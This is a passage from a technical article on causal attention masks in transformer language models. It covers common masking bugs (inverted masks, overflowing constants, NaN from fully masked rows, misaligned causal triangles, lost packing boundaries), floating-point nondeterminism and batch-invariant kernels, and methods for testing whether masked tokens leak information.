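The error in the fourth row of the table comes from confusing two kinds of mask. A tokenizer usually marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0, while attention adds 0 to the scores of allowed positions and a large negative number to the scores of forbidden ones. Lightrun's *Mismatch of implementations of attention mask in transformers and tokenizers* reproduces a bug report in which a user complained about this mismatch in BERT. BERT's code converts the tokenizer's mask into the kind attention needs, but a developer who writes a new attention function has to remember this step.

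### Constants that are too small or too large

Many programs add a large negative number instead of −∞. The last row of the table shows why this is unsafe. With the original token, a constant of −10 gives the right answer to two decimal places, so the mask seems to work, but a token with a high enough score can still change the answer.

A mask that adds a larger negative constant still fails if the scores are large enough. In 32-bit arithmetic, a masked weight is exactly zero if the masked score is more than about 104 below the highest score in its row. Adding −10,000 achieves this for ordinary scores. But a forbidden score of 12,000 is still 2,000 after masking, so the forbidden token gets almost all of the query's attention weight if the other scores are ordinary.

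This may have happened in T5, Google's encoder-decoder language model. Lightrun's *Corrupted Relative Attention in T5 Decoder* reproduces a bug report from a user who trained T5 on nearly random text. Each text had the answer "correct" or "restaurant", chosen at random, so there was nothing to learn, but the training loss still fell to almost zero. At the colon in "answer:", the model predicted whichever of the two words the user had put next. With a working causal mask, the word after the colon could not have changed that prediction.

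The library masked scores with −10,000 at the time. One of its maintainers thought this might be the cause, because T5's internal values are unusually large, but had never seen the problem in other T5 experiments. The discussion does not prove this explanation. The suggested fix was to use the most negative number the format can hold, which PyTorch provides as `torch.finfo(dtype).min`.

The lowest finite number depends on the format. It is −65,504 in float16 and about $-3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in float32. In *The dtype of attention mask should match the qkv states*, Yiming1894 describes a model whose mask always used the float32 minimum, even when the queries, keys and values had a narrower format. Converting the mask to that format turns the constant into −∞. Adding a causal mask and a padding mask in float16 also produces −∞ wherever both contain −65,504.

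An overflow to −∞ does no harm in a row that still has an allowed key, since the theorem requires −∞. But it can cause trouble elsewhere in the code, for example in programs that compute the mask as $(1 - m) \times C$, where $m$ is 1 for allowed positions and $C$ is the constant. If $C$ overflows to −∞, every allowed position gets $0 \times -\infty$, which is NaN, the code for an invalid number. In the forum thread *How to fix NaN in the Bert layer?*, a user reported infinite mask values and NaN in mixed-precision training, although 32-bit training had worked.

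Yiming1894's fix limits the constant to the lowest finite value in the queries' number format. This keeps the mask finite, but the program then needs a separate rule for rows with no allowed key.

### Rows with nothing to read

Left padding produces rows in which every key is masked, because the causal mask lets the first padding token attend only to itself and the padding mask blocks that too. The softmax formula then divides zero by zero.

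The result depends on the constant. If all three keys in the running example are forbidden, the outcomes in 32-bit arithmetic are as follows.

| Number added to all three scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | NaN, NaN, NaN | NaN |
| 32-bit minimum | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 26.67 |
| −10,000 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | 37.51 |

The 32-bit minimum is so large in magnitude that adding 2, 1 or 3 doesn't change it, so all the scores become equal and the output is a plain average over forbidden tokens. With −10,000, the differences between the scores remain, and softmax gives exactly the weights it would give without a mask. Neither result causes a visible problem if the row belongs to padding and the program discards its output. If the row belongs to a real token, for instance because of a mistake in a document mask, the finite constant lets forbidden tokens influence that token's output.

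NaN is easier to notice but harder to contain. PyTorch's developers long kept NaN as the output for rows with no valid scores, partly because users could discard those rows. *Add a private _safe_softmax*, a note on a change to PyTorch's code, explains why discarding the output is not enough. In its example, the program keeps only the row with valid scores, yet the gradient of the other row is still NaN.

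The thread *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values* follows the damage further. A user had masked every key for the last of five queries and left that query out of the loss, but training still produced invalid gradients. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of query $i$ on key $j$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at $i$, the gradient for the value at $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i w_{ij}\, g_i$$

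For the discarded query, the gradient $g_i$ is zero but every attention weight $w_{ij}$ is NaN. Zero times NaN is NaN, so this one row makes the gradient of every value NaN. If the program then updates the model's parameters, they can all become NaN.

The change to PyTorch gives fully masked rows an output of zero, as the FlashAttention kernels do. PyTorch's developers chose a method that takes little compute, replacing NaN with zero after softmax, and they acknowledge that it would also hide a NaN caused by infinite or invalid scores. The change does not help a program that computes softmax itself. The reference code in *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, the documentation page for PyTorch's main attention function, still adds −∞ before an ordinary softmax, so a copy of that code returns NaN for these rows.

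Another repair is to let a fully masked row attend to some tokens. Some Hugging Face model code unmasks such rows because one of PyTorch 2.1's attention kernels returned NaN for them. The padding position then attends to tokens it should not, which is safe only if no real token attends to that position and the loss excludes it.

### Invalid values behind a zero weight

A correct weight of zero doesn't protect against an invalid value. If the third value is NaN, the output at position 2 is

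$$0.731 \times 10 + 0.269 \times 20 + 0 \times \text{NaN} = \text{NaN}$$

A fully masked padding row can therefore corrupt real tokens one layer later. Its output in the first layer is NaN, so its key and value in the second layer are NaN too. The second-layer outputs for real tokens then become NaN, even though their attention weight on the padding token is zero.

An overflow has the same effect. In float16, a value above the format's range becomes infinite, and $0 \times \infty$ is NaN. Whether this happens depends on the content of the forbidden token, so the token has influenced an output the mask was meant to shield. The symptom is NaN at real positions, but only for some inputs.

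Multiplying the forbidden values by zero does not fix this, for the same reason. The program has to overwrite them with zeros or use a kernel that never loads them. Unused slots in a preallocated KV cache need the same treatment because they can contain leftover numbers.

### True can mean "read" or "ignore"

Masks often hold True and False instead of numbers. In PyTorch's `scaled_dot_product_attention`, True means that a query may attend to a key. In the padding mask of the older `MultiheadAttention`, True means that the key is padding and the query must not attend to it. PyTorch warns about this difference and recommends inverting the mask with `~mask` when moving from `MultiheadAttention` to `scaled_dot_product_attention`.

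For position 2 in the running example, the correct mask for the newer function is True, True, False. With the opposite meaning, position 2 reads only position 3 and its output is 50. An inverted causal mask for three tokens looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1\\ 0&0&1\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a causal mask is inverted, every position except the last reads only the later tokens that the mask should hide, including the next one, which it has to predict. The last position has nothing to read. The inverted mask has the same shape and type as the correct one, so checking those doesn't reveal the mistake.

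The Transformers library's code for Meta's Llama 4 built a causal mask with 0 for allowed positions and a large negative number for forbidden ones, then converted it to True and False. Zero converts to False and any other number to True, so the allowed positions became False, which PyTorch's attention function treats as forbidden. Hugging Face's *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* records the fix. The contributor suspected that nobody had thoroughly tested this version of the attention code. Converting with `mask == 0` is safe because it gives True for allowed positions and False for all others.

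The meaning of a mask's values can also change between versions of the same software. PyTorch once reversed it in its `masked_softmax` function to match `MultiheadAttention`.

### Two ways to align a causal triangle

A causal mask is a triangle within a square table when there are as many queries as keys. With a KV cache, a program may have only a few new queries and many stored keys, so the table is a rectangle and the triangle can start from either of two corners. If there are $n_q$ queries and $n_k$ keys, query $i$ may read key $j$ when

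$$j \le i \quad \text{(top-left)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad j \le i + n_k - n_q \quad \text{(bottom-right)}$$

FlashAttention switched from one to the other in version 2.1. PyPI's *Flash Attention*, the official page for the software, shows the change for two queries and five keys:

$$\text{2.0: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{2.1: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

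Suppose the cache holds three tokens and the program adds two more. The queries are at positions 4 and 5, so the table for version 2.1 is correct. With the older table, position 4 reads only the first token and not itself. Nothing leaks from later tokens, but the model loses most of its context and writes worse text.

Now suppose a program saves memory by computing attention for a five-token text in pieces, first comparing the queries at positions 1 and 2 with all five keys. The older table is correct for this program. The newer one lets position 1 read tokens 2, 3 and 4, so the causal guarantee fails. Upgrading from 2.0 to 2.1 would fix the first program and break the second, without any change to either program's code.

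PyTorch's attention function aligns the causal mask to the top-left corner when a developer switches on its causal option. A user who processed long prompts in pieces objected to this in *Scaled_dot_product_attention not useful for inference*. With three new queries and five keys, the top-left mask allows 6 of the 15 connections, but the correct mask allows 12. PyTorch also offers both alignments as separate objects and notes that they are equivalent when there are as many queries as keys. This is the case in ordinary training, so a model can train correctly and then fail when it generates text with a cache.

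Switching to a different attention backend can have the same effect as an upgrade. NVIDIA lists the alignment as one difference between two backends that its Transformer Engine library can use.

The fix is to build the mask explicitly from each token's position in the full text. Hugging Face's *Update modeling_attn_mask_utils.py* contains code that does this when a call has several queries and a different number of keys, with a comment that PyTorch's automatic mask may be wrong in that case. The code can omit the mask for a single new token, because that token may attend to everything before it.

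### Inputs and targets shifted twice, or not at all

A causal mask hides the next token, but the program must also use that token as the target, so the inputs and targets must be one place apart. In the Transformers library, the model shifts the labels itself, and the caller supplies an unshifted copy of the text as labels. The table shows what happens with "The cat sat down" if the caller shifts the labels as well, or if neither the caller nor the model does.

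| Token at the position | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct target | cat | sat | down |
| Target after two shifts | sat | down | none |
| Target without a shift | The | cat | sat |

Shifting the labels twice trains the model to predict the word after next. No information leaks, but the task is harder and the model learns to skip words. A participant in *Where does the Transformers do the target text shifting in causal LM?* shifted the labels by hand while fine-tuning a German version of GPT-2, and the loss did not fall after 50,000 samples.

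If the targets aren't shifted relative to the inputs, the model only has to copy the token it has just read. The causal mask is still correct, since no position attends to a later token, but it no longer hides the answer. The loss can fall almost to zero while the model learns nothing about the next token.

The Transformers library once had this fault when training used label smoothing, a technique that discourages excessive confidence. In that case, the library computed the loss outside the model and so bypassed the model's own shift. Hugging Face's *Shifting labels for causal LM when using label smoother* describes the fix, which added the missing shift to the outside computation. A developer can catch either mistake by printing the first few input tokens next to the targets that the loss function finally receives.

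### Masks that never reach the attention function

A correct mask has no effect if some layer of software discards it. The Transformers library lets developers register their own attention function, for example to record its results. Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* explains that if they don't also register a mask function, the library passes no mask at all. A developer who changes only a small detail of the attention code can therefore lose the causal mask, which allows later tokens to influence earlier ones.

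The repair takes one more line. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* registers both functions under the same name:

```python
AttentionInterface.register("my_attention", my_attention)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("my_attention", sdpa_mask)
```

Fast code paths can also replace a mask. According to an answer in the forum thread *Causal masking hint*, PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention` can switch to a faster method when the caller doesn't request attention weights and supplies no padding mask. The faster method handles masking internally and overrides the caller's mask. A developer who passes a document mask where the function expects an ordinary causal one could therefore lose the document boundaries.

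In another forum thread, *T5*, a user found that left padding changed the model's predictions even with a mask for the padding. According to a reply, this happened because the function that prepares inputs for text generation did not pass the decoder's mask to the model.

### Document boundaries that disappear

Packed training is especially prone to silent masking errors because fast kernels need a list of document boundaries, not just a mask. Until a fix in 2024, packing with FlashAttention-2 in the Transformers library ignored the boundaries between training examples. IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* reports that the resulting attention between examples reduced quality and slowed learning. The fix inferred the boundaries from where the position ids restarted, but at first it covered only 14 model types.

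Hugging Face's current guide, *Padding-free training*, no longer recommends relying on position ids to separate documents. The library checks whether position ids restart only when the batch size is 1. Suppose each row of a batch contains "Birds sing" and "Snow fell overnight", with position ids 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. If the batch has one row, the library finds the second zero and separates the documents. But if it has two rows, "overnight" can attend to "Birds" unless the caller supplies the boundaries another way, and in the earlier example its attention output becomes 9.6 instead of 6.

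Position ids don't separate sequences in layers that use convolution or linear attention, which is a form of recurrence. Hugging Face names Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 as models with such layers. These layers need the boundaries between sequences as separate arguments so that they can reset. Without those arguments, the kernels treat the whole batch as one sequence and give no error or warning. Even when the caller supplies them, a missing software package can undo the separation, because the library then falls back on slower code that ignores the boundaries.

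Hugging Face leaves out a runtime check to support `torch.compile`, a PyTorch tool that speeds up a model by translating its operations into a fixed program in advance. Such a program cannot easily include a check that inspects the data and chooses what to do next. Inferring boundaries inside the model causes similar problems, since it interrupts the compiled program and makes the accelerator chip wait while data moves to the main processor. For the same reason, the library searches for restarts only when the batch size is 1, which is uncommon in real training.

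These objections do not apply to work done before the batch enters the model. Hugging Face's recommended repair is a data collator, the component that assembles each batch, which calculates the boundaries there:

```python
DataCollatorWithFlattening(return_flash_attn_kwargs=True,
                           return_seq_idx=True)
```

The first option supplies the boundaries for attention, and the second numbers the documents for the recurrent and convolutional layers. An ordinary attention mask conflicts with the packed layout, so the caller should not add one.

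Other training software also has to handle this gap. Twinkle's *Padding-Free Training* describes a patch for Qwen3.5, whose original code does not reset the state of its linear-attention layers between packed documents. According to VeOmni, its general attention adapter does not recreate the boundaries between documents. The program has to get them from the complete sequence before dividing it among several chips, because a chip with only one slice can't determine where the documents began.

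NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.common.packing* uses a mask that labels each token with its document's number, such as 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 0 for two documents and one padding token. Code that distinguishes only zero from nonzero would treat the first five tokens as one document. NVIDIA therefore replaces the library function that reads the mask, a change developers have to apply before training starts.

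A program can make the safe behavior automatic. According to PyTorch's *Sample packing*, the fine-tuning library torchtune applies a document mask and restarts the position ids whenever the user turns packing on. If the hardware does not support its preferred attention method, torchtune uses another and keeps both protections.

### Why a lower loss can hide a mistake

Developers judge most changes by whether the loss goes down. A broken causal mask lowers the loss by letting the model see tokens it is supposed to predict, so the mistake looks like an improvement. Loss on held-out text doesn't expose the mistake if the same faulty code computes it, because the model can see later tokens in that text too.

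The T5 user could recognize the leak because the answers were random. A model that can't see the answer can do no better on average than give each of the two words a probability of one half, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on that word. A loss near zero therefore required a leak. When the user removed the answer from the decoder's input during evaluation, the model always predicted the same word.

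Ordinary text has no known minimum loss of this kind. A sudden fall in loss to almost zero would still look suspicious, but a small leak can be mistaken for a better design, as happened in HubRouter.

Lost document boundaries are also hard to notice, because the neighboring documents usually contain little that helps with the prediction, so the loss neither collapses nor rises sharply. Zhao and colleagues could see the harm because they also trained a model with a document mask. A developer who trains only one model has no such comparison, and so no reason to suspect a mistake.

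## Does the guarantee hold exactly in floating-point arithmetic?

The proofs so far assumed exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of almost every operation. Rounding affects content influence and shape influence differently. If only the content of a masked token changes, the outputs that the mask shields stay the same to the last bit, under conditions that most programs meet. If the number of tokens or requests changes, the last bits often change too, even where exact arithmetic would give the same result.

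### Changing only the content of a masked token

Suppose two runs use the same kernels on arrays of the same shape and differ only in a masked token. The token's weight is also exactly 0 in floating point. Adding 0 to a sum requires no rounding and leaves the sum unchanged, so the token doesn't affect the denominator. It doesn't affect the numerator either if its value is finite.

The kernel makes rounding errors when it adds the allowed terms, but it adds the same numbers in the same order in both runs, so the errors are identical. The earlier proof by induction therefore still works if "the same vector" means "the same bits" at every step.

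Hardware usually computes position-wise operations for many tokens at once, as one matrix multiplication, but each row of the result depends only on that token's row and the weights. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic proof tool to confirm this for its own kernels: a token's row has the same bits as if the kernel had processed that token alone, whatever the other rows contain.

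A masked value could change the sign of an output that is zero, but this exception is harmless. Floating point has both +0 and −0, and a weight of 0 gives +0 when multiplied by a positive value and −0 when multiplied by a negative one. If the output is −0, adding +0 turns it into +0, while adding −0 leaves it unchanged. The two zeros count as equal, and the difference disappears once the program adds a nonzero number.

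### Attention in tiles

Fast kernels such as FlashAttention do not compute all the scores of a query before applying softmax. They go through the keys in small groups called tiles. For each query, the kernel keeps the highest allowed score so far, $m$, the sum of the exponentials, $z$, and the weighted sum of the values, $u$. If $\hat{s}_j$ are the scores in a tile after masking, the kernel computes

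$$m' = \max(m, \max_j \hat{s}_j), \qquad \alpha = e^{m-m'}, \qquad z' = \alpha z + \sum_j e^{\hat{s}_j-m'}, \qquad u' = \alpha u + \sum_j e^{\hat{s}_j-m'} v_j$$

Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from overflowing. When a tile contains a new maximum, $\alpha$ rescales the old sums to match. After the last tile, the output is $u/z$.

In the three-token example, the query at position 2 has scores of 2, 1 and 3, the values are 10, 20 and 50, and the mask forbids the third key. With one key per tile, the running numbers are as follows.

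| After key | $m$ | $z$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.368 | 17.358 |
| 3 (masked) | 2 | 1.368 | 17.358 |

The output is $17.358 / 1.368 = 12.69$, as before. The third key does not change any of the three numbers, because its masked score cannot raise the maximum and the exponential of that score is zero.

The kernel has to apply the mask before it computes the maximum. Otherwise, a forbidden score of 30 would increase $m$ to 30. The extra factor would cancel in $u/z$ in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, however, every term would round differently, so forbidden content would affect the output through rounding alone.

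Often the mask blocks a query from reading an entire tile. A kernel that skips such a tile never loads its keys or values, so even an invalid number there can't spread. A kernel that processes the tile usually gets $\alpha = 1$ and adds only zeros.

A fully masked tile needs special care if it comes first, as can happen with a sliding window. The running maximum is still $-\infty$ at that point, and $-\infty - (-\infty)$ is invalid. Qin and colleagues found that one of vLLM's kernels can replace this maximum with 0. If the allowed scores are −3 and −4, the maximum stays at 0, and the exponentials are 0.050 and 0.018 instead of 1 and 0.368. Their ratio is the same, but the rounding can differ. Whether the kernel processes the tile depends on how it groups the queries, so this is shape influence. Vosti's kernel avoids the problem by copying the old $m$, $z$ and $u$ unchanged whenever a tile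 has no allowed key for the query.

Content influence is therefore exactly absent if the network meets the assumptions of the theorem and two further conditions hold:

- The kernel applies the mask before it takes the maximum.
- Both runs use the same hardware, software and array shapes, and the kernel adds numbers in an order that does not depend on forbidden content.

In a test that meets all these conditions, the difference should be exactly zero. Vosti's proof, like the theorem, assumes that the forbidden values are finite, but the program does not check this while running.

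### Why the number of tokens can change the result

Floating-point addition is not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, $1000+4$ rounds back to 1000 each time, and the total is 1000. If it adds the last two fours first, it gets 8. Then $1000+4$ still rounds to 1000, but $1000+8$ rounds to 1010.

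Suppose a kernel always splits a sum into two halves so that two parts of the chip can work at the same time, and four masked tokens each append a zero to the sum.

| Terms | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1000, 4, 4, 4 | (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) | 1010 |
| 1000, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | (1000 + 4 + 4 + 4) + (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) | 1000 |

The zeros add nothing to the sum, but they move the boundary between the halves, which changes the result from 1010 to 1000. The result depends on how many masked tokens there are, but not on what they contain. If the kernel always used groups of two instead of two equal halves, the extra zeros would form their own groups and the result would stay at 1010.

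A proof in exact arithmetic cannot rule out rounding differences in floating-point arithmetic. In *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, Gong (2026) changes attention so that a token whose vector $h$ is all zeros has no effect, even without a mask. Each key's exponential is multiplied by $\lVert h \rVert^2 / (\tau + \lVert h \rVert^2)$, where $\tau$ is a small positive constant. This factor is 0 for a zero vector, so inserting such a token leaves every other output the same, provided the other tokens keep their position numbers. Gong proves this for real numbers, but on a computer the longer sum may still round differently.

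### How a busy server changes an answer

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token. A common explanation is that the parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of additions unpredictable too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that this is not the main cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits each time. In the kernels that a language model normally uses to produce text, the order of addition does not depend on which parallel computations finish first.

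The order of the additions does depend on the batch size. A kernel can give each row to one part of the chip when there are many rows, but with few rows it may split each row's sum among several parts to keep them all busy. One demonstration in the post multiplies a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and the results differ by up to 1,669.25. This example exaggerates the usual error because it adds products of up to a million that largely cancel out.

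A server batches requests that arrive together, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. Because the user can't see or control the batch size, the answer seems to vary at random. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that no information leaks between requests in a batch.

The same problem affects the KV cache. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32 and handles cached keys separately from new ones. With 80 cached keys and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 keys fill four blocks. The blocks have different boundaries, so the sums can round differently.

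### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token has a much higher logit than the next one. But if two tokens have logits of 10.001 and 10.000, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the program then outputs a different token. The model then processes a different text, so later differences no longer come from rounding.

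Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. After that, Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. When the lab used kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

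In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how soon two answers to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then ran them again with six requests arriving per second and batched together. Each answer was 512 tokens long. In the results shown for 80 of the requests, the two answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, however, most differed again almost immediately.

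Mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive, because a tiny change in a router's scores can send a token to a different expert. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-42's method, which discards tokens that a second computation does not reproduce. It discarded 45% of the tokens from a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and 24% from an ordinary model of similar size. They suggest this sensitivity in routing as one explanation for the difference.

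### Batch-invariant and position-invariant kernels

Some kernels give a token the same bits in any batch, and others do so only if the batch size stays the same. Let $F_n(X)_i$ be a kernel's result for item $i$ in a batch $X$ of $n$ items. Zhao and colleagues define a kernel as batch-invariant if

$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j \quad \text{for all } n, m, i, j.$$

The size of the batch, the other items in it and the item's place then make no difference. A kernel is position-invariant if, for every reordering $P$ of a batch of fixed size,

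$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X).$$

Moving an item to another place in the batch then moves its result without changing it. The table combines findings from Gond et al. and Zhao et al. for common operations. The last two rows cover models that run on several chips, which must add up their partial results.

| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
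| Standard RMSNorm | No | Yes |
| FlashAttention, each query's keys in one group | Yes | Yes |
| FlashAttention, keys split among parts of the chip | No | No |
| Addition across chips in a ring | No | No |
| Addition across chips in a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

A computation can be position-invariant and still let one item's content influence another's result. For example, batch normalization with statistics from the current batch can satisfy the second formula, because reordering the batch doesn't change its mean, but every item still affects every other. Zhao and colleagues therefore also assume that masks, separate caches and position-wise operations isolate each request. Gond and colleagues explain that, given this isolation, other tokens in a batch can affect a result only through execution choices, such as which partial sums the kernel adds together.

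### The cost of identical bits

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for matrix multiplication, RMSNorm and attention. A standard attention kernel might split 1,000 keys into four groups of 250 when it needs four-way parallelism, and into a different number of groups at another time. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 keys in the last group. In a test, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the new kernels, up from 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, another program for running language models on servers, builds on this work.

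The slower kernels affect every request in a batch, even if only one user needs reproducible output. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang with 11 ordinary requests, which together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them required reproducible output, the total fell to about 415, which the paper reports as a 56% loss.

Their alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the kernels always add in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, and discards the rest. It also replaces the cached keys and values, because these can differ slightly between runs even when the tokens match. In the same test with one reproducible request, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

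CORUN, the system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the shapes fixed from the start. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with masked padding. This padding keeps the total constant and so prevents the shape influence that a varying amount of padding can cause. CORUN also stops the attention kernel from splitting keys during generation and ties the random numbers for sampling to each request instead of its place in the batch.

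On three large models, CORUN produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits busy servers best, since with only one active request it was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 slots.

The two papers report conflicting results for LLM-42's speed when every request must be reproducible. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one test, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The two groups used different models and numbers of simultaneous requests, and each was comparing its own system with others.

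### Testing and proving that the bits match

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in several pieces, or reuse cached keys and values from an earlier request with the same beginning. Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model, hardware and software setup, the same prompt and initial sampling state always lead to logits with identical bits. They tested vLLM, SGLang and their own system, Vosti, against this definition.

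Each cell below shows the number of comparisons in which every bit of the logits matched, first for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and then for Gemma 3 (4 billion).

| System | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt in pieces (of 90) | Generating against reading the same text (of 384) | Reused cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 177 / 70 | 49 / 0 | 53 / 5 | 3 / 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 296 / 193 | 90 / 0 | 384 / 5 | 14 / 11 |
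| SGLang, deterministic mode | 296 / 206 | 90 / 70 | 384 / 5 | 14 / 10 |
| Vosti | 296 / 296 | 90 / 90 | 384 / 384 | 14 / 14 |

The special modes of vLLM and SGLang worked perfectly for Llama with the attention kernel used here, but not for Gemma, which has sliding windows in some layers. Whether the kernel applies the window depends on an upper limit on text length for the whole batch, and applying it also changes how the kernel divides the sums. One user's long prompt can therefore change the last bits of another user's output, even in a mode meant to prevent this.

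Vosti chooses its kernels in advance and never changes them based on the current load. One proof shows that its attention has a bitwise form of prefix invariance. If two runs have the same query at position $p$ and the same keys and values up to $p$, the attention output at $p$ has the same bits, however many tokens follow. A second proof covers the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than vLLM's ordinary modes.

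The proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU's basic operations are correct. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixtures of experts or recurrent layers. A deterministic program can also produce wrong output, since one that always returned zeros would meet the definition.

On an ordinary server, a developer can claim that if all shapes stay fixed, changing another user's text does not change any bit of a request's output in one pass through the network. This claim does not extend to a whole answer, because the other user's text affects the length of that user's answer, and therefore how many requests share the batch at later steps. Another person's words can change the rounding in an answer, and occasionally its text, even though no token in that answer can attend to them. Preventing this requires kernels or scheduling that make the output bits independent of shape.

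## How can the guarantee be checked on a real model?

A developer can examine the code that moves information between positions, or run the model and test whether a forbidden token has any effect. Only examining the code can rule out influence for every input, because it can use the theorem about dependency sets. A test can refute the guarantee with one counterexample, but a test that finds none covers only the inputs, lengths and settings tried. Tests are still necessary because the program may depart from the intended design, in which case a proof about that design does not apply to it.

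| Method | What a bad result proves | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the masks | Attention has a forbidden path | Paths outside attention; whether the program uses the mask |
| Tracing dependencies through the code | The model has a forbidden path, used or not | Mistakes in the trace and in code that the trace takes on trust |
| Changing a forbidden token | The token has influence | Other inputs, lengths and settings |
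| Checking gradients | Small changes to the token's vector have influence | Larger changes, as well as other inputs, lengths and settings |
| Comparing full and shortened texts | Later tokens, or their number, have influence | Other inputs and lengths; leaks too small to tell from rounding |

### Reading the masks and tracing the code

The quickest check is to print the mask for a short text and compare it with the intended one. Hugging Face's AttentionMaskVisualizer shows which tokens a model can and cannot attend to. An inverted or misaligned mask is easy to spot this way.

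However, the attention kernel may never receive the displayed mask, and the mask doesn't cover any path outside attention. A model made only of Mamba layers has no attention mask. To cover the whole network, a developer has to include a zero-one matrix in the product for every operation that combines positions.

Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, describes a model that shows how much there can be to trace. It is a language model designed to keep learning without forgetting earlier material. Its attention layers have a causal mask, but information can also travel by three other routes, each with its own safeguard:

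- A router passes a signal from each layer to the next, where it changes the attention queries. Part of this signal is an average over positions, and the average at position $t$ covers only positions before $t$.
- A memory stores vectors from earlier texts. The model reads it while processing a text but writes to it only after the backward pass, so a token cannot use the memory to reach an earlier position in the same text.
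- Training repeats old pieces of text. The program chooses them before it adds the current batch to the store, so a batch never comes back as its own practice material.

The trace also has to follow quantities that legitimately depend on later tokens. In this model, the reward at position $t$ depends on the vector at position $t+1$. This reward affects the training loss and the choice of what to store in memory, but not the outputs of the current pass. If a developer later reused it inside the network, every position would receive information about the next token.

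The router also includes a competition step. This step is position-wise if features compete only within a single position, but it can leak information between positions if the positions compete with one another. A developer has to read the code to find out which kind of competition it uses.

### Changing a forbidden token

The most direct test is to run the model twice, changing a forbidden token in the second run, and compare the outputs that the mask should shield from that token. If both runs have the same shapes and use the same kernels, the difference should be exactly zero, even in floating-point arithmetic.

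Whether the test reveals a leak depends on the replacement token. In the earlier example of expert-choice routing, a new third token with a score of 0.5 displaced the second token. A replacement with a score of 0.3 would have changed nothing for the other tokens, and the test would have missed the leak. A developer should therefore try many replacements.

### Checking gradients

A gradient check computes the derivative of a shielded output with respect to each token's starting vector. One backward pass from a single output covers every input position (a row of the Jacobian), whereas changing one token and rerunning the model shows that token's effect on every output (a column).

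A nonzero derivative disproves the guarantee, but a derivative of zero at one point does not prove independence. Suppose an early output contains the term $\max(0, x-5)$, where $x$ is a number in a later token's vector. At $x = 3$, the term and its derivative are both 0. Replacing the later token with one that has $x = 7$ changes the term to 2.

Routing has the same problem. A very small change in a score usually leaves an expert's choice of tokens unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though a different token could change the choice completely. *Lory*, which merges experts for each segment, deliberately blocks the gradient through its first routing decision, so a gradient check would miss that path too.

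Summing the outputs before the backward pass can also hide a leak. The probabilities for the next token always sum to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero whatever the mask does. Giving each output a random weight before summing avoids this.

### Comparing a full text with a shortened one

Comparing a full text with a shortened one can find faults that a changed token cannot, such as length-dependent rotary frequencies.

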